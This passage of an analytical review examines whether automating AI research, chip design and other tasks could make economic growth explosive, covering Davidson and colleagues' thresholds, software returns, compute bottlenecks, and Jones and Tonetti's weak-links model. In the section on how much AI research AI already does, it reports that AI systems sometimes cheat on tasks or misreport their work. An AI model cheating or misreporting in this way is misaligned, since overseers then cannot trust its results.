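- Machines do a share fY of production, so output eventually rises by fY percent, and the extra output buys more chips.
- General technology improves by fA × rA percent. As in the single-sector condition, dividing by the labour share gives the larger eventual rise in output.

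The sum is the further percentage by which the AI workforce grows after one trip around the loop. If it is above 1, each round of growth is larger than the last. If general research is fully automated and nothing else is automated, the condition reduces to the one for a single research sector.

### The thresholds

Davidson and colleagues use returns of about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, with a labour share of 0.6. If machines did every task, the sum would be 1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53 = 7.53. Growth becomes explosive when the sum reaches 1, so automating 1 ÷ 7.53 = 13 percent of tasks everywhere would be enough. The last column repeats the calculation with a lower return for chips.

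| What machines take over | Sum at full automation | Share needed (percent) | Share needed if chip returns are 3 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same share of everything | 7.53 | 13 | 18 |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17 | 25 |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20 | 33 |
| Software research only | 1 | 100 (borderline) | 100 (borderline) |
| Ordinary production only | 1 | 100 (borderline) | 100 (borderline) |
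| General research only | 0.53 | Never enough | Never enough |

Automating a fifth of chip research would do more than automating every laboratory outside computing.

The loop also amplifies gains below the threshold. If machines did 10 percent of tasks everywhere, the sum would be 0.75, and growth would not explode. But a 1 percent increase in the AI workforce would lead to a further increase of 0.75 percent, then 0.57 percent and so on, for a total of about 4 percent.

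The variable f is the share of tasks that are automated, not the share of workers who use AI. A chip designer who asks an AI system to check a circuit still does the work of designing it. Surveys of AI use are therefore weak evidence of how close an economy is to any of these thresholds.

### Why chip research counts for so much

A return of 5 is consistent with the finding that doubling chip density takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971, and both follow from the same data. An 18-fold rise over 43 years is growth of 6.7 percent a year, while chip density grew by 35 percent a year. Dividing 35 by 6.7 gives 5.2, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density. Research productivity fell because the number of researchers kept rising, but the extra researchers still produced a lot of progress.

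The figure of 5 is probably too high for AI because it counts all of the industry's research spending, including equipment. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note from an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that people's thinking might be 60 percent of the total. If AI replaces only the thinking, the return falls to 3. Forethought then doubles this because better chips also allow more capable AI systems. It lowers the result to about 4 because the easy improvements are running out, and then reduces it further for physical limits. These adjustments are rough guesses, but they matter more than any dispute about software, since chips account for two-thirds of the 7.53.

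Forethought also estimates the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. The odds are about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for robots that build more chip factories. With all three together, they rise to about 90 percent. Forethought adds the returns from the different loops, as Davidson and colleagues do, but this isn't independent support for the method, because Forethought's note draws on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors.

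### How soon growth would explode

The condition determines whether growth explodes, but not when. For that, Davidson and colleagues simulate the model, starting from recent trends in AI progress.

| Automated share | Sum in the condition | Years until output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5 percent of everything else | 1.33 | About 6 |
| 20 percent of everything | 1.51 | About 9 |
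| 15 percent of everything | 1.13 | About 16 |

(One sentence of the paper swaps the last two times, but more automation has to bring the explosion sooner.)

The first case has a lower sum than the second, but growth explodes earlier because software was already improving very quickly, so the loop runs fast from the start once software is fully automated. The six-year figure is therefore sensitive to the growth rates used in the simulation. If every rate in the model were half as high, the same path would take twelve years. If the return to chip research were 3, automating 15 percent of everything would not cause an explosion.

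The assumed investment is another weak point. The loop works only if the economy turns extra output into chips and research fast enough. Davidson and colleagues themselves call the simulation's investment rates unrealistic, and they give a slower variant in an appendix. Chips also take time to make, however much money is available. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a lab can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Only a few such hardware cycles fit into a six-year forecast.

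The low thresholds also require tasks to be fairly easy to substitute for one another. With an elasticity of substitution of one and a fifth of chip research automated, a 1,000-fold larger AI workforce raises research effort fourfold (1,000^0.2), and a larger one would raise it further. With an elasticity of 0.5, a formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* implies that even unlimited AI labour on that fifth would raise research effort by only 56 percent, because the remaining tasks would limit the total. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode in that case, but only if automation keeps spreading to further tasks quickly enough rather than stopping at 13 or 20 percent.

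### Returns to software research

Software is the part of the loop that AI companies are closest to automating, and its return is near the borderline value of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argued that feedback in software could overcome diminishing returns even without better chips.

Researchers estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The most recent example is *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which measures effort by the staff of leading AI companies. That has grown about 2.4-fold a year (0.86 in logarithmic terms). For efficiency, the paper combines four estimates of how quickly the computing AI systems need for the same task is falling, which gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in logarithmic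 terms). The return is therefore 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

The answer depends heavily on the efficiency figure. The best match among the four estimates is the fall in the computing needed to run a model that reaches a given score on a graduate-level science test. Using that estimate alone would give a return of about 1.4, while the low end of the paper's range for efficiency growth would give about 0.5.

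Earlier estimates vary just as much. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess, while Davidson and Houlden started from computer vision and adjusted for other kinds of AI progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, covers three areas of AI research, two of which appear below.

| Estimate | Kind of software | Central estimate | Range |
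|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1, and there are reasons to distrust it. For the number of researchers, Ho and Whitfill count people who have published papers in the area. If progress in language models also depended on people in neighbouring fields, whose numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate would be wrong. Ho and Whitfill also think the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise.

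The growth of computing power biases most of these estimates. AI companies were buying far more chips during the years in question, and some new methods work well only with a lot of computing. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, has a large advantage in big training runs but a fairly modest one in small runs. An estimate that credits the whole gain to researchers will therefore overstate what they could do with a fixed number of chips.

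Other errors push the estimates down. Most of the estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also mainly measure efficiency, which may understate the value of more capable systems. Chan and colleagues list errors in both directions without suggesting that they cancel out, which seems right.

For an explosion, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough. It infers this speed from the length of the tasks AI can complete, and gets a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. When the paper draws its inputs at random from their ranges, both requirements hold in 49 percent of cases. As the paper warns, this is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the author's choice of ranges. An explosion happens in 85 percent of the cases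 in the top fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the bottom fifth.

A low return to software would rule out an explosion driven by software alone, but it would only increase the automation needed for one that includes chips. If the return were only 0.5, fully automating software research would contribute 0.5 to the sum. Machines would then have to do about 8 percent of the tasks in chip research, general research and production to supply the rest. With a chip return of 3, they would have to do 11 percent.

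### How fast a software loop would run

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if AI did all AI research and Ho and Whitfill's estimates continued to hold. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so every doubling of software quality raises its growth rate by 31 percent (2^0.39 = 1.31). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4. After about a year and a half, software improves ten times as fast as at the start.

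A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, whereas duplication of work should make the rate less than double. Halving both λ and β leaves the return to research at about 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 2.7 years and requires software to become about 130,000 times better, compared with about 360 times in the original calculation. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible, and the return must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits. If λ is low, the loop is much more likely to reach those limits before the tenfold speed-up.

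The starting workforce could be very large in any case. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce) a day. In one set of tests, a model produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would stop serving customers to do research.

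Two researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, wrote "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" with seven other economists. The paper breaks the feedback loop into separate links, the most uncertain of which is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. METR (2026) calls the paper's numerical estimates "very loose", but says that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

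### Whether experiments need scarce computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI generates many more ideas but the number of chips stays fixed, testing may become the constraint on progress.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power, and gets opposite results from two models. In the first, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so more research labour can make up for fewer experiments. The second model assumes that experiments have to get bigger as the largest AI systems do. The elasticity of substitution is then close to zero, and extra labour achieves little without more computing power. More efficient algorithms don't remove this bottleneck, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full-scale training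 by the same proportion.

Even values between these extremes have very different consequences. Suppose that thinking and computing power are equally important, and AI supplies unlimited thinking.

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up with fixed computing power |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| Close to 0 | Almost none |

A forum post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, makes a similar calculation for the first row and gets a limit of about 30-fold. At that speed, ten years of software progress would take four months. Anyone living through those months would have trouble telling this from explosive growth, but growth in the model would not be explosive, since the pace could never exceed the limit and would later fall as ideas got harder to find.

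The disagreement is about whether small experiments show what will work at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small ones with some success, and AI might get better at it. But some of the most valuable ideas, such as the transformer, look unimpressive in small experiments. Whitfill and Wu had little data on either research computing or wages, so their two estimates can't settle the question.

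A feedback loop that included chip production would ease this constraint by supplying more computing power for experiments. But that computing power would grow only as fast as factories could make chips, which removes much of the reason to expect a software explosion to be sudden.

### The time each round takes

In the equations so far, every improvement feeds back immediately. In reality, a company has to train a new model before the model can do any research, and large training runs can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, calls the time for one cycle of this feedback the generation time, and shows that whether growth can reach infinity depends on it.

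If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too. For example, suppose every generation takes six months, and software becomes 2 times better in the first, 4 times better in the second, 8 times better in the third and so on. After three years it is about 2 million times better. This growth is much faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

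Reaching infinity in a finite time requires the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, which doubles their own speed, so each doubling takes half as long as the last and infinitely many fit into four years. But if the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so infinity is never reached.

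Ord also questions the standard equation. Because it raises technology to a power, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Other equations fit the evidence equally well and give a growth rate that rises forever without technology ever becoming infinite, which Trammell and Korinek call a Type I explosion. Ord thinks growth will most likely speed up as machines shorten the generation time, settle at a fast but steady rate once the generation time can't fall any further, and finally slow as AI approaches its limits.

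So the explosion dates from Davidson and colleagues' simulation should not be taken literally, even if its estimates of returns are all correct. But AI progress could still be very fast. Ord notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of AI progress every year. A forecast of 30 percent economic growth depends more on how far the generation time can fall than on whether the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

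Current measurements can't establish that an explosion is coming. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on returns and generation times at every level of technology, including levels nobody has reached. A return above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but the return could drop next year.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to say whether an infection will spread: above 1, each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines an equivalent for AI research:

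reproduction number = (share of the gain that gets through × gain in research productivity) ÷ increase in difficulty

Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI could raise the productivity of AI research by 3 percent, but only half of that gain gets through testing, review and training to the next model. Suppose further progress also becomes 2 percent harder. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.75, so the improvement fades over successive generations. If the whole gain reached the next model, the number would be 1.5 and improvements would build on one another. With research fully automated and no losses, the reproduction number equals the return to software research, λ ÷ β.

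This framing is useful because it separates the speed of progress from self-amplification. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that doubles its spending on research progresses faster, but its reproduction number stays the same. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that AI is improving itself. The number can also pass 1 well before anyone notices an acceleration, so the lack of a visible acceleration is poor evidence that AI isn't improving itself. In this model too, the delay between generations limits the speed of progress, however much a company spends.

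Several companies can pass the threshold together even if none would alone. For example, if two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published work, shared tools and departing staff, the number for the pair is 1.1. Assessing each company separately would miss this combined effect.

In Burtsev's scenario without feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years and far more capable AI arrives 72 years later. Weak feedback that never passes the threshold brings the first date forward by less than three years and the second by about 22. Very strong feedback cuts the 72-year gap to less than six months. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes, not from data, so the scenarios don't indicate which outcome is likely. They show that feedback can greatly shorten the time between human-level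 and far more capable AI even if it has only a modest effect on when human-level AI arrives.

### How much AI research AI already does

According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic also has a broader measure, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. To calculate it, Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over.

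If the 26 percent figure for software research applied to the whole industry, it would contribute only 0.26 to the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition. For growth to become explosive, machines would also have to do about 11 percent of the tasks in chip research, general research and production. Even 0.26 is too high, because people still supervise the work and Anthropic is probably ahead of most companies. Anthropic has not published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check which tasks make up the other 74 percent. If those tasks need the most judgement, the automated share may rise more slowly from here.

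Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is speeding up the company's work, but that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor unaided. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They also report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

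Forecasts of full automation mostly extend a trend in task length. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that this time horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and about every 131 days from 2023. Chan and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about three months. At that rate, AI systems would be able to handle projects of several months by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and consider full automation in that time a serious possibility.

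The trend has held up well, but the forecast extrapolates it a long way. As Ord notes, the longest tasks in METR's tests take a person about 16 hours, and METR says the tests can't measure time horizons beyond that. A project lasting months may also differ in kind from a long task, because someone has to decide which questions are worth pursuing and notice when the original plan was wrong.

### Mathematics and laboratory science

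Progress in AI research may be a poor guide to progress elsewhere. Mathematics requires little besides thinking. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can often check it, so an AI system can make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from this kind of training. AI research has some of the same advantages because a program can measure whether a change made an algorithm faster, although the test uses computing power.

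A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and a drug trial can't finish until patients get better or worse. These experiments also cost more and give noisier results. More thinking can help choose better experiments, but it can't make each one finish sooner. New materials need supply chains, and new medicines need regulators' approval. Chan and colleagues accept that, for these reasons, even AI that is better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress very much.

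The condition for explosive growth can partly account for this. Full automation of general research contributes 0.53 only if machines take over all of it, including the physical work. If thinking made up 60 percent of the inputs, as Forethought supposes for chip research, automating all the thinking would contribute 0.32. The share of thinking presumably ranges from nearly 100 percent in mathematics to far less in drug development. An AI system that proves difficult theorems is therefore good evidence of what machines can do for software, but much weaker evidence of how soon they could double a pharmaceutical company's output.

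## Allowing for tasks that machines do not take over

The low thresholds for explosive growth assume that an economy can make up for the tasks machines don't do by doing more of the tasks they do. If it can't, the work left to people holds back everything else. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links". The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

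*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) turns this idea into a model of the US economy. Output combines many tasks, all of them essential because the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below one. Within each task, though, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and companies use whichever is cheaper. For example, farmers have always had to till their fields, but they once did it by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

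Automating a task brings no gain at first, because a company switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. For example, Jones and Tonetti guess that today's graduates are not much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than graduates were in 1950.

### What perfect machines would add

Suppose machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would then be this multiple of its old level:

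(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of total costs that those tasks account for today. With σ at 0.5, the calculation is like working out a train's average speed. If one stretch of track takes up 2 percent of the travel time, crossing it instantly would multiply the average speed by 1 ÷ 0.98, an increase of about 2 percent, because the rest of the journey would take as long as before.

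Software makes up about 2 percent of US output. For cognitive work, s is one third, because two-thirds of output goes to labour and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for work someone could do remotely on a computer.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Rise in output, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2 percent) | 0.9 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent |
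| All cognitive work (s = one third) | 19 percent | 50 percent | 238 percent |

These gains raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If machines took over all cognitive work within a decade, the 50 percent gain would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth for ten years and nothing after that. With σ at 0.3, the smaller gain would add less than 2 points a year over the same decade.

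The formula probably understates the gain from cognitive work, because it assumes that displaced workers do nothing and everyone else's job stays the same. If the economy could instead spend the displaced workers' former pay on more of the remaining inputs at today's prices, the exponent would be 1 ÷ (1 − σ), and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 78 percent instead of 19. This is a best case, since analysts can't quickly become electricians and freeing them doesn't add land or buildings. Erdil and Besiroglu let people move to the remaining tasks, which is why they got a 100-fold rise in output from automating nine-tenths of all tasks at σ = 0.5, while the formula here gives a tenfold rise.

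Forecasts for the next ten years are lower still, because they count only what AI is likely to do in that time. The economist Daron Acemoglu combined estimates of which tasks AI can affect with estimates of the cost savings. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), he found that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent over the decade, and by less than 0.53 percent after allowing for tasks that are hard to learn because success is hard to define. Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach with different data and got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure over the decade.

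### Baumol's cost disease

If productivity rises quickly in some tasks and slowly in others, overall growth eventually falls towards the rate of the slow ones. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As productivity rises in the fast part of the economy, wages rise everywhere, so the slow part becomes more expensive and takes up a growing share of spending.

Suppose an economy consists of two equally important tasks, σ is 0.5, and each task keeps the same workers and equipment. Productivity rises by 10 percent a year in one task and 0.5 percent in the other. Output grows by about 5 percent a year at first, but growth slows to 1.4 percent a year after 25 years and 0.6 percent after 50. Productivity in the faster task is still rising by 10 percent a year, but by year 50 that task accounts for only about 1 percent of costs.

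An economy can avoid this only by moving tasks from the slow group to the fast one. Automation therefore counteracts Baumol's effect, and which of the two is stronger depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which machines learn from data and automation is the stronger force even when tasks are complements. Machines improve at the next task to be automated about as fast as at the ones they already do, so the economy eventually becomes fully automated. This result applies to the very long run, and the model does not predict when full automation would happen.

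### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks switched to machines each year.

To work out how much faster machines improved than people, they first account for automation, which makes workers look more productive because the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks. This raises labour-augmenting productivity by the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year and σ at 0.3, that is 1.7 ÷ 0.7 = 2.4 percent a year. Labour-augmenting productivity actually grew by 2.3 percent, which leaves −0.1 percent for people getting better at their tasks and for everything else. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so improving machines must have contributed the other 1.3 points. Capital earned 35 percent of income,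 so machines improved faster than people by 1.3 ÷ 0.35, or about 3.7 points a year (3.6 with unrounded figures).

3.6 is a minimum. The calculation assumes that companies tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs, and the lead would be larger if those costs were well above average. Jones and Tonetti justify the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess, and badly at tasks people find easy, such as walking.

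They then estimate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost. Better machines would have made the tasks they already did so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost zero, instead of the actual 42 percent, and further improvements would have had almost no effect. In four industries, if no new tasks had been automated after 1987, the estimated loss ranges from 20 percent of TFP growth in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles.

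The exercise assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly with no new tasks to sell them for, which is unlikely. It also doesn't settle how much growth came from automation. Switching a task to a machine contributes zero by itself, so the answer depends on how much of the machine's later improvement one credits to the decision to install it. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a seminar that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, puts automation's contribution at around half.

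### Two simulations

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Companies spend part of their output on finding ideas, ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research. The same loop drives the explosion models, but here σ between tasks is 0.3.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern and machines keep their lead of 3.6 points a year. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been without any acceleration.

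In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where their lead is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The second simulation begins around 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the rate the United States has actually had. It describes what would follow if machines everywhere started to improve like computers, so the explosion in growth comes about 40 years after that change, whenever it happens.

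Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three assumptions about the last tasks:

| What happens to the last tasks | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth if AI follows past patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | Rises to 100 percent | Explosive |
| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays around 36 percent | Climbs very slowly to 19 percent a year |
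| People always do 3 percent | Falls to zero | Falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve |

The tasks they think people might keep for at least several decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If people kept 5 percent of tasks and machines were infinitely good at the rest, output would be 3.6 times as high with σ at 0.3, or 20 times as high with σ at 0.5. So the economy in the last row would grow slowly but be very rich. In the first simulation, all three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so decades of data would not show which one the economy was on.

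Whether growth explodes in the middle case depends on the strength of the loop, which is roughly

(growth in people's own productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

Growth explodes if this value exceeds 1. For the historical pattern, it is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.98, and the full model gives 0.95. Both are close to the threshold, and raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the calculated value from 0.98 to 1.3. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4 percent and σ at 0.3, the value is about 2.

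In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, though he says the change may take 30 years instead of five. He also warns that weak links could make AI's harms arrive before its benefits. Automating most of an economy's tasks may raise output only a little while people still have to do a few essential ones, but someone who uses AI to damage a single essential link, such as the financial system, could cause great harm at once.

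### How much rests on σ and on ChatGPT

Nobody has measured σ between tasks for the whole economy, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A review of that literature by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues argues for an average of 0.3. Alwyn Young found 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because companies automate more tasks when machines become cheaper, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

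They also point out that the share of income going to computers has fallen since 2000, despite an enormous increase in computing power. This is what we would expect if σ were below one. But it doesn't show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.75, and the gain from automating cognitive work is more than ten times as large at 0.75.

The automation rate is a bigger problem. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead of hiring research assistants to read the history of each industry. They had it list 100 or more tasks that had been essential to an industry since at least 1950, then estimate what fraction of each task machines did in one year of each decade. The automated share is the average of these fractions across tasks.

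They rightly call this a "heroic measurement". The answers have no margins of error yet. Their instructions to the model for the car industry refer to the fraction of farms that have automated a task, evidently a leftover from the version for agriculture. A list of tasks that have existed since 1950 also leaves out any that companies have since made unnecessary.

The main results are very sensitive to errors in ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If the true rate is half the estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most TFP growth could have come from something other than automation. The results are less sensitive to changes in σ.

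| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum lead of machines over people (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (percent) | 57 | 87 | 134 | Not given |

(A loss of 134 percent means that TFP would have fallen.)

The main idea holds despite these problems. Output is very unlikely to grow without limit if half of all essential tasks do not improve. But a forecast as precise as 2.5 percent growth by 2075 depends on numbers that nobody has yet measured well.

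### How the results changed in 2026

The figures above come from the March 2026 draft. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change, as they soon did.

| | January | March | May (slides) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | Not given |
| Minimum lead of machines over people (points a year) | 6.2 | 3.6 | Not given |
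| Extra income by 2060 if AI follows past patterns (percent) | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers (percent) | Not simulated | 9.6 | 13.0 |

The change in σ had the largest consequences. In slides from January, the loop had a strength of 1.40, and income became infinite after about 178 years even if people always kept a vanishing share of tasks. By March, income no longer became infinite in the same case. But the forecast for the next few decades hardly changed. In all the versions, if AI follows past patterns, incomes in 2040 are forecast to be only 3 or 4 percent higher than they would otherwise have been.

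In July, the blog Bayesian Investor cited a later draft in which σ is 0.2. A lower σ would normally slow the simulated growth, but the fast scenario in that draft still reaches 13 percent by 2040, so other inputs presumably changed too. Charles Jones's essay has since appeared in a journal. According to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by that journal's managing editor, the essay includes a calculation in which replacing half of all economic inputs raises GDP by 19 percent. The March draft's assumptions give the same increase for replacing only a third. The formula gives 19 percent for half if σ is 0.2, so anyone quoting the figure should also state the assumptions behind it.

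### Whether bottlenecks can be removed

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that nothing in the January model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Coey considers the model a reasonable way to measure past automation but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy.

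One of Coey's objections is that research in the model improves all tasks together, whereas real companies would concentrate on the bottlenecks. If one task held back a trillion-dollar industry, solving it would be very profitable. But companies had the same incentive in 1950, so the historical automation rate already reflects their efforts to remove their worst bottlenecks. For the objection to hold, AI would have to make those efforts more successful than in the past.

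Companies can also remove a bottleneck without automating it. Email, for example, made many letters unnecessary rather than speeding up their delivery. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task, but not for the task to disappear. Their method could therefore understate how much companies can gain by reorganising work around what machines do well.

Coey also suggests that people and machines may do a bottleneck task together. In the model, either people or machines do each task, so a better computer never makes a person better at a human task. If AI let a nurse look after twice as many patients, the bottleneck would ease even though no machine had replaced the nurse. Radiology is a real example of a job that AI has only partly automated. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Charles Jones notes that there are more of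 them now than there were then, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and faster machines have made the others more valuable.

Coey's most important suggestion is to treat AI systems as digital workers, whose number grows with investment rather than with the birth rate. This would remove the model's main constraint on growth, the slow improvement of human labour, but only for tasks that digital workers can do. Coey also expects AI to change how productive research is, and points out that the model can't represent AI improving itself because it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. Coey admits that these extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

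### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

Bayesian Investor mainly objects that Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from machines that each did one thing. A combine harvester can't learn another task, so every new task needed its own invention, and the last tasks took a long time to automate. AI systems can apply what they learn in one task to others. On this view, AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, but data that end between 2017 and 2023 would barely show it. Bayesian Investor expects robots that match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

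The point about the data is a good one, because a trend estimated from tractors and spreadsheets can't show how fast a general-purpose system will spread. AI has also since become good at many kinds of cognitive work that no earlier machine could do. The forecast for robots has much less support. Bayesian Investor bases it on extending METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to physical work, and on the claim that only fairly ordinary hardware engineering remains to be done. Self-driving cars are a reason for more caution. Charles Jones uses them as his example of slow progress, because more than 20 years have passed since they completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA.

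Both March simulations use a σ of 0.3, but growth in 2040 is close to 10 percent in the one where machines improve faster and barely above 2 percent in the other. This doesn't support Bayesian Investor's claim that the low σ explains almost all of Jones's slow growth. Bayesian Investor also argues that σ would stop mattering once machines had taken over human work, but it would still matter if energy became the scarce input, because it would determine how much a shortage of energy held back everything else.

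### Automation that outruns bottlenecks

Davidson and colleagues found that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this too. The two papers therefore disagree more about how fast automation will spread than about theory, and Jones and Tonetti's model can be used to calculate how fast it would have to spread for growth to accelerate sharply.

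If capital's share of income is stable, automation raises growth in output per person by the rate of automation divided by 1 − σ. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over about 17 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. That is ten times the historical rate and about four times the rate in the computer industry. With σ at 0.5, machines would need to take over only 12 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

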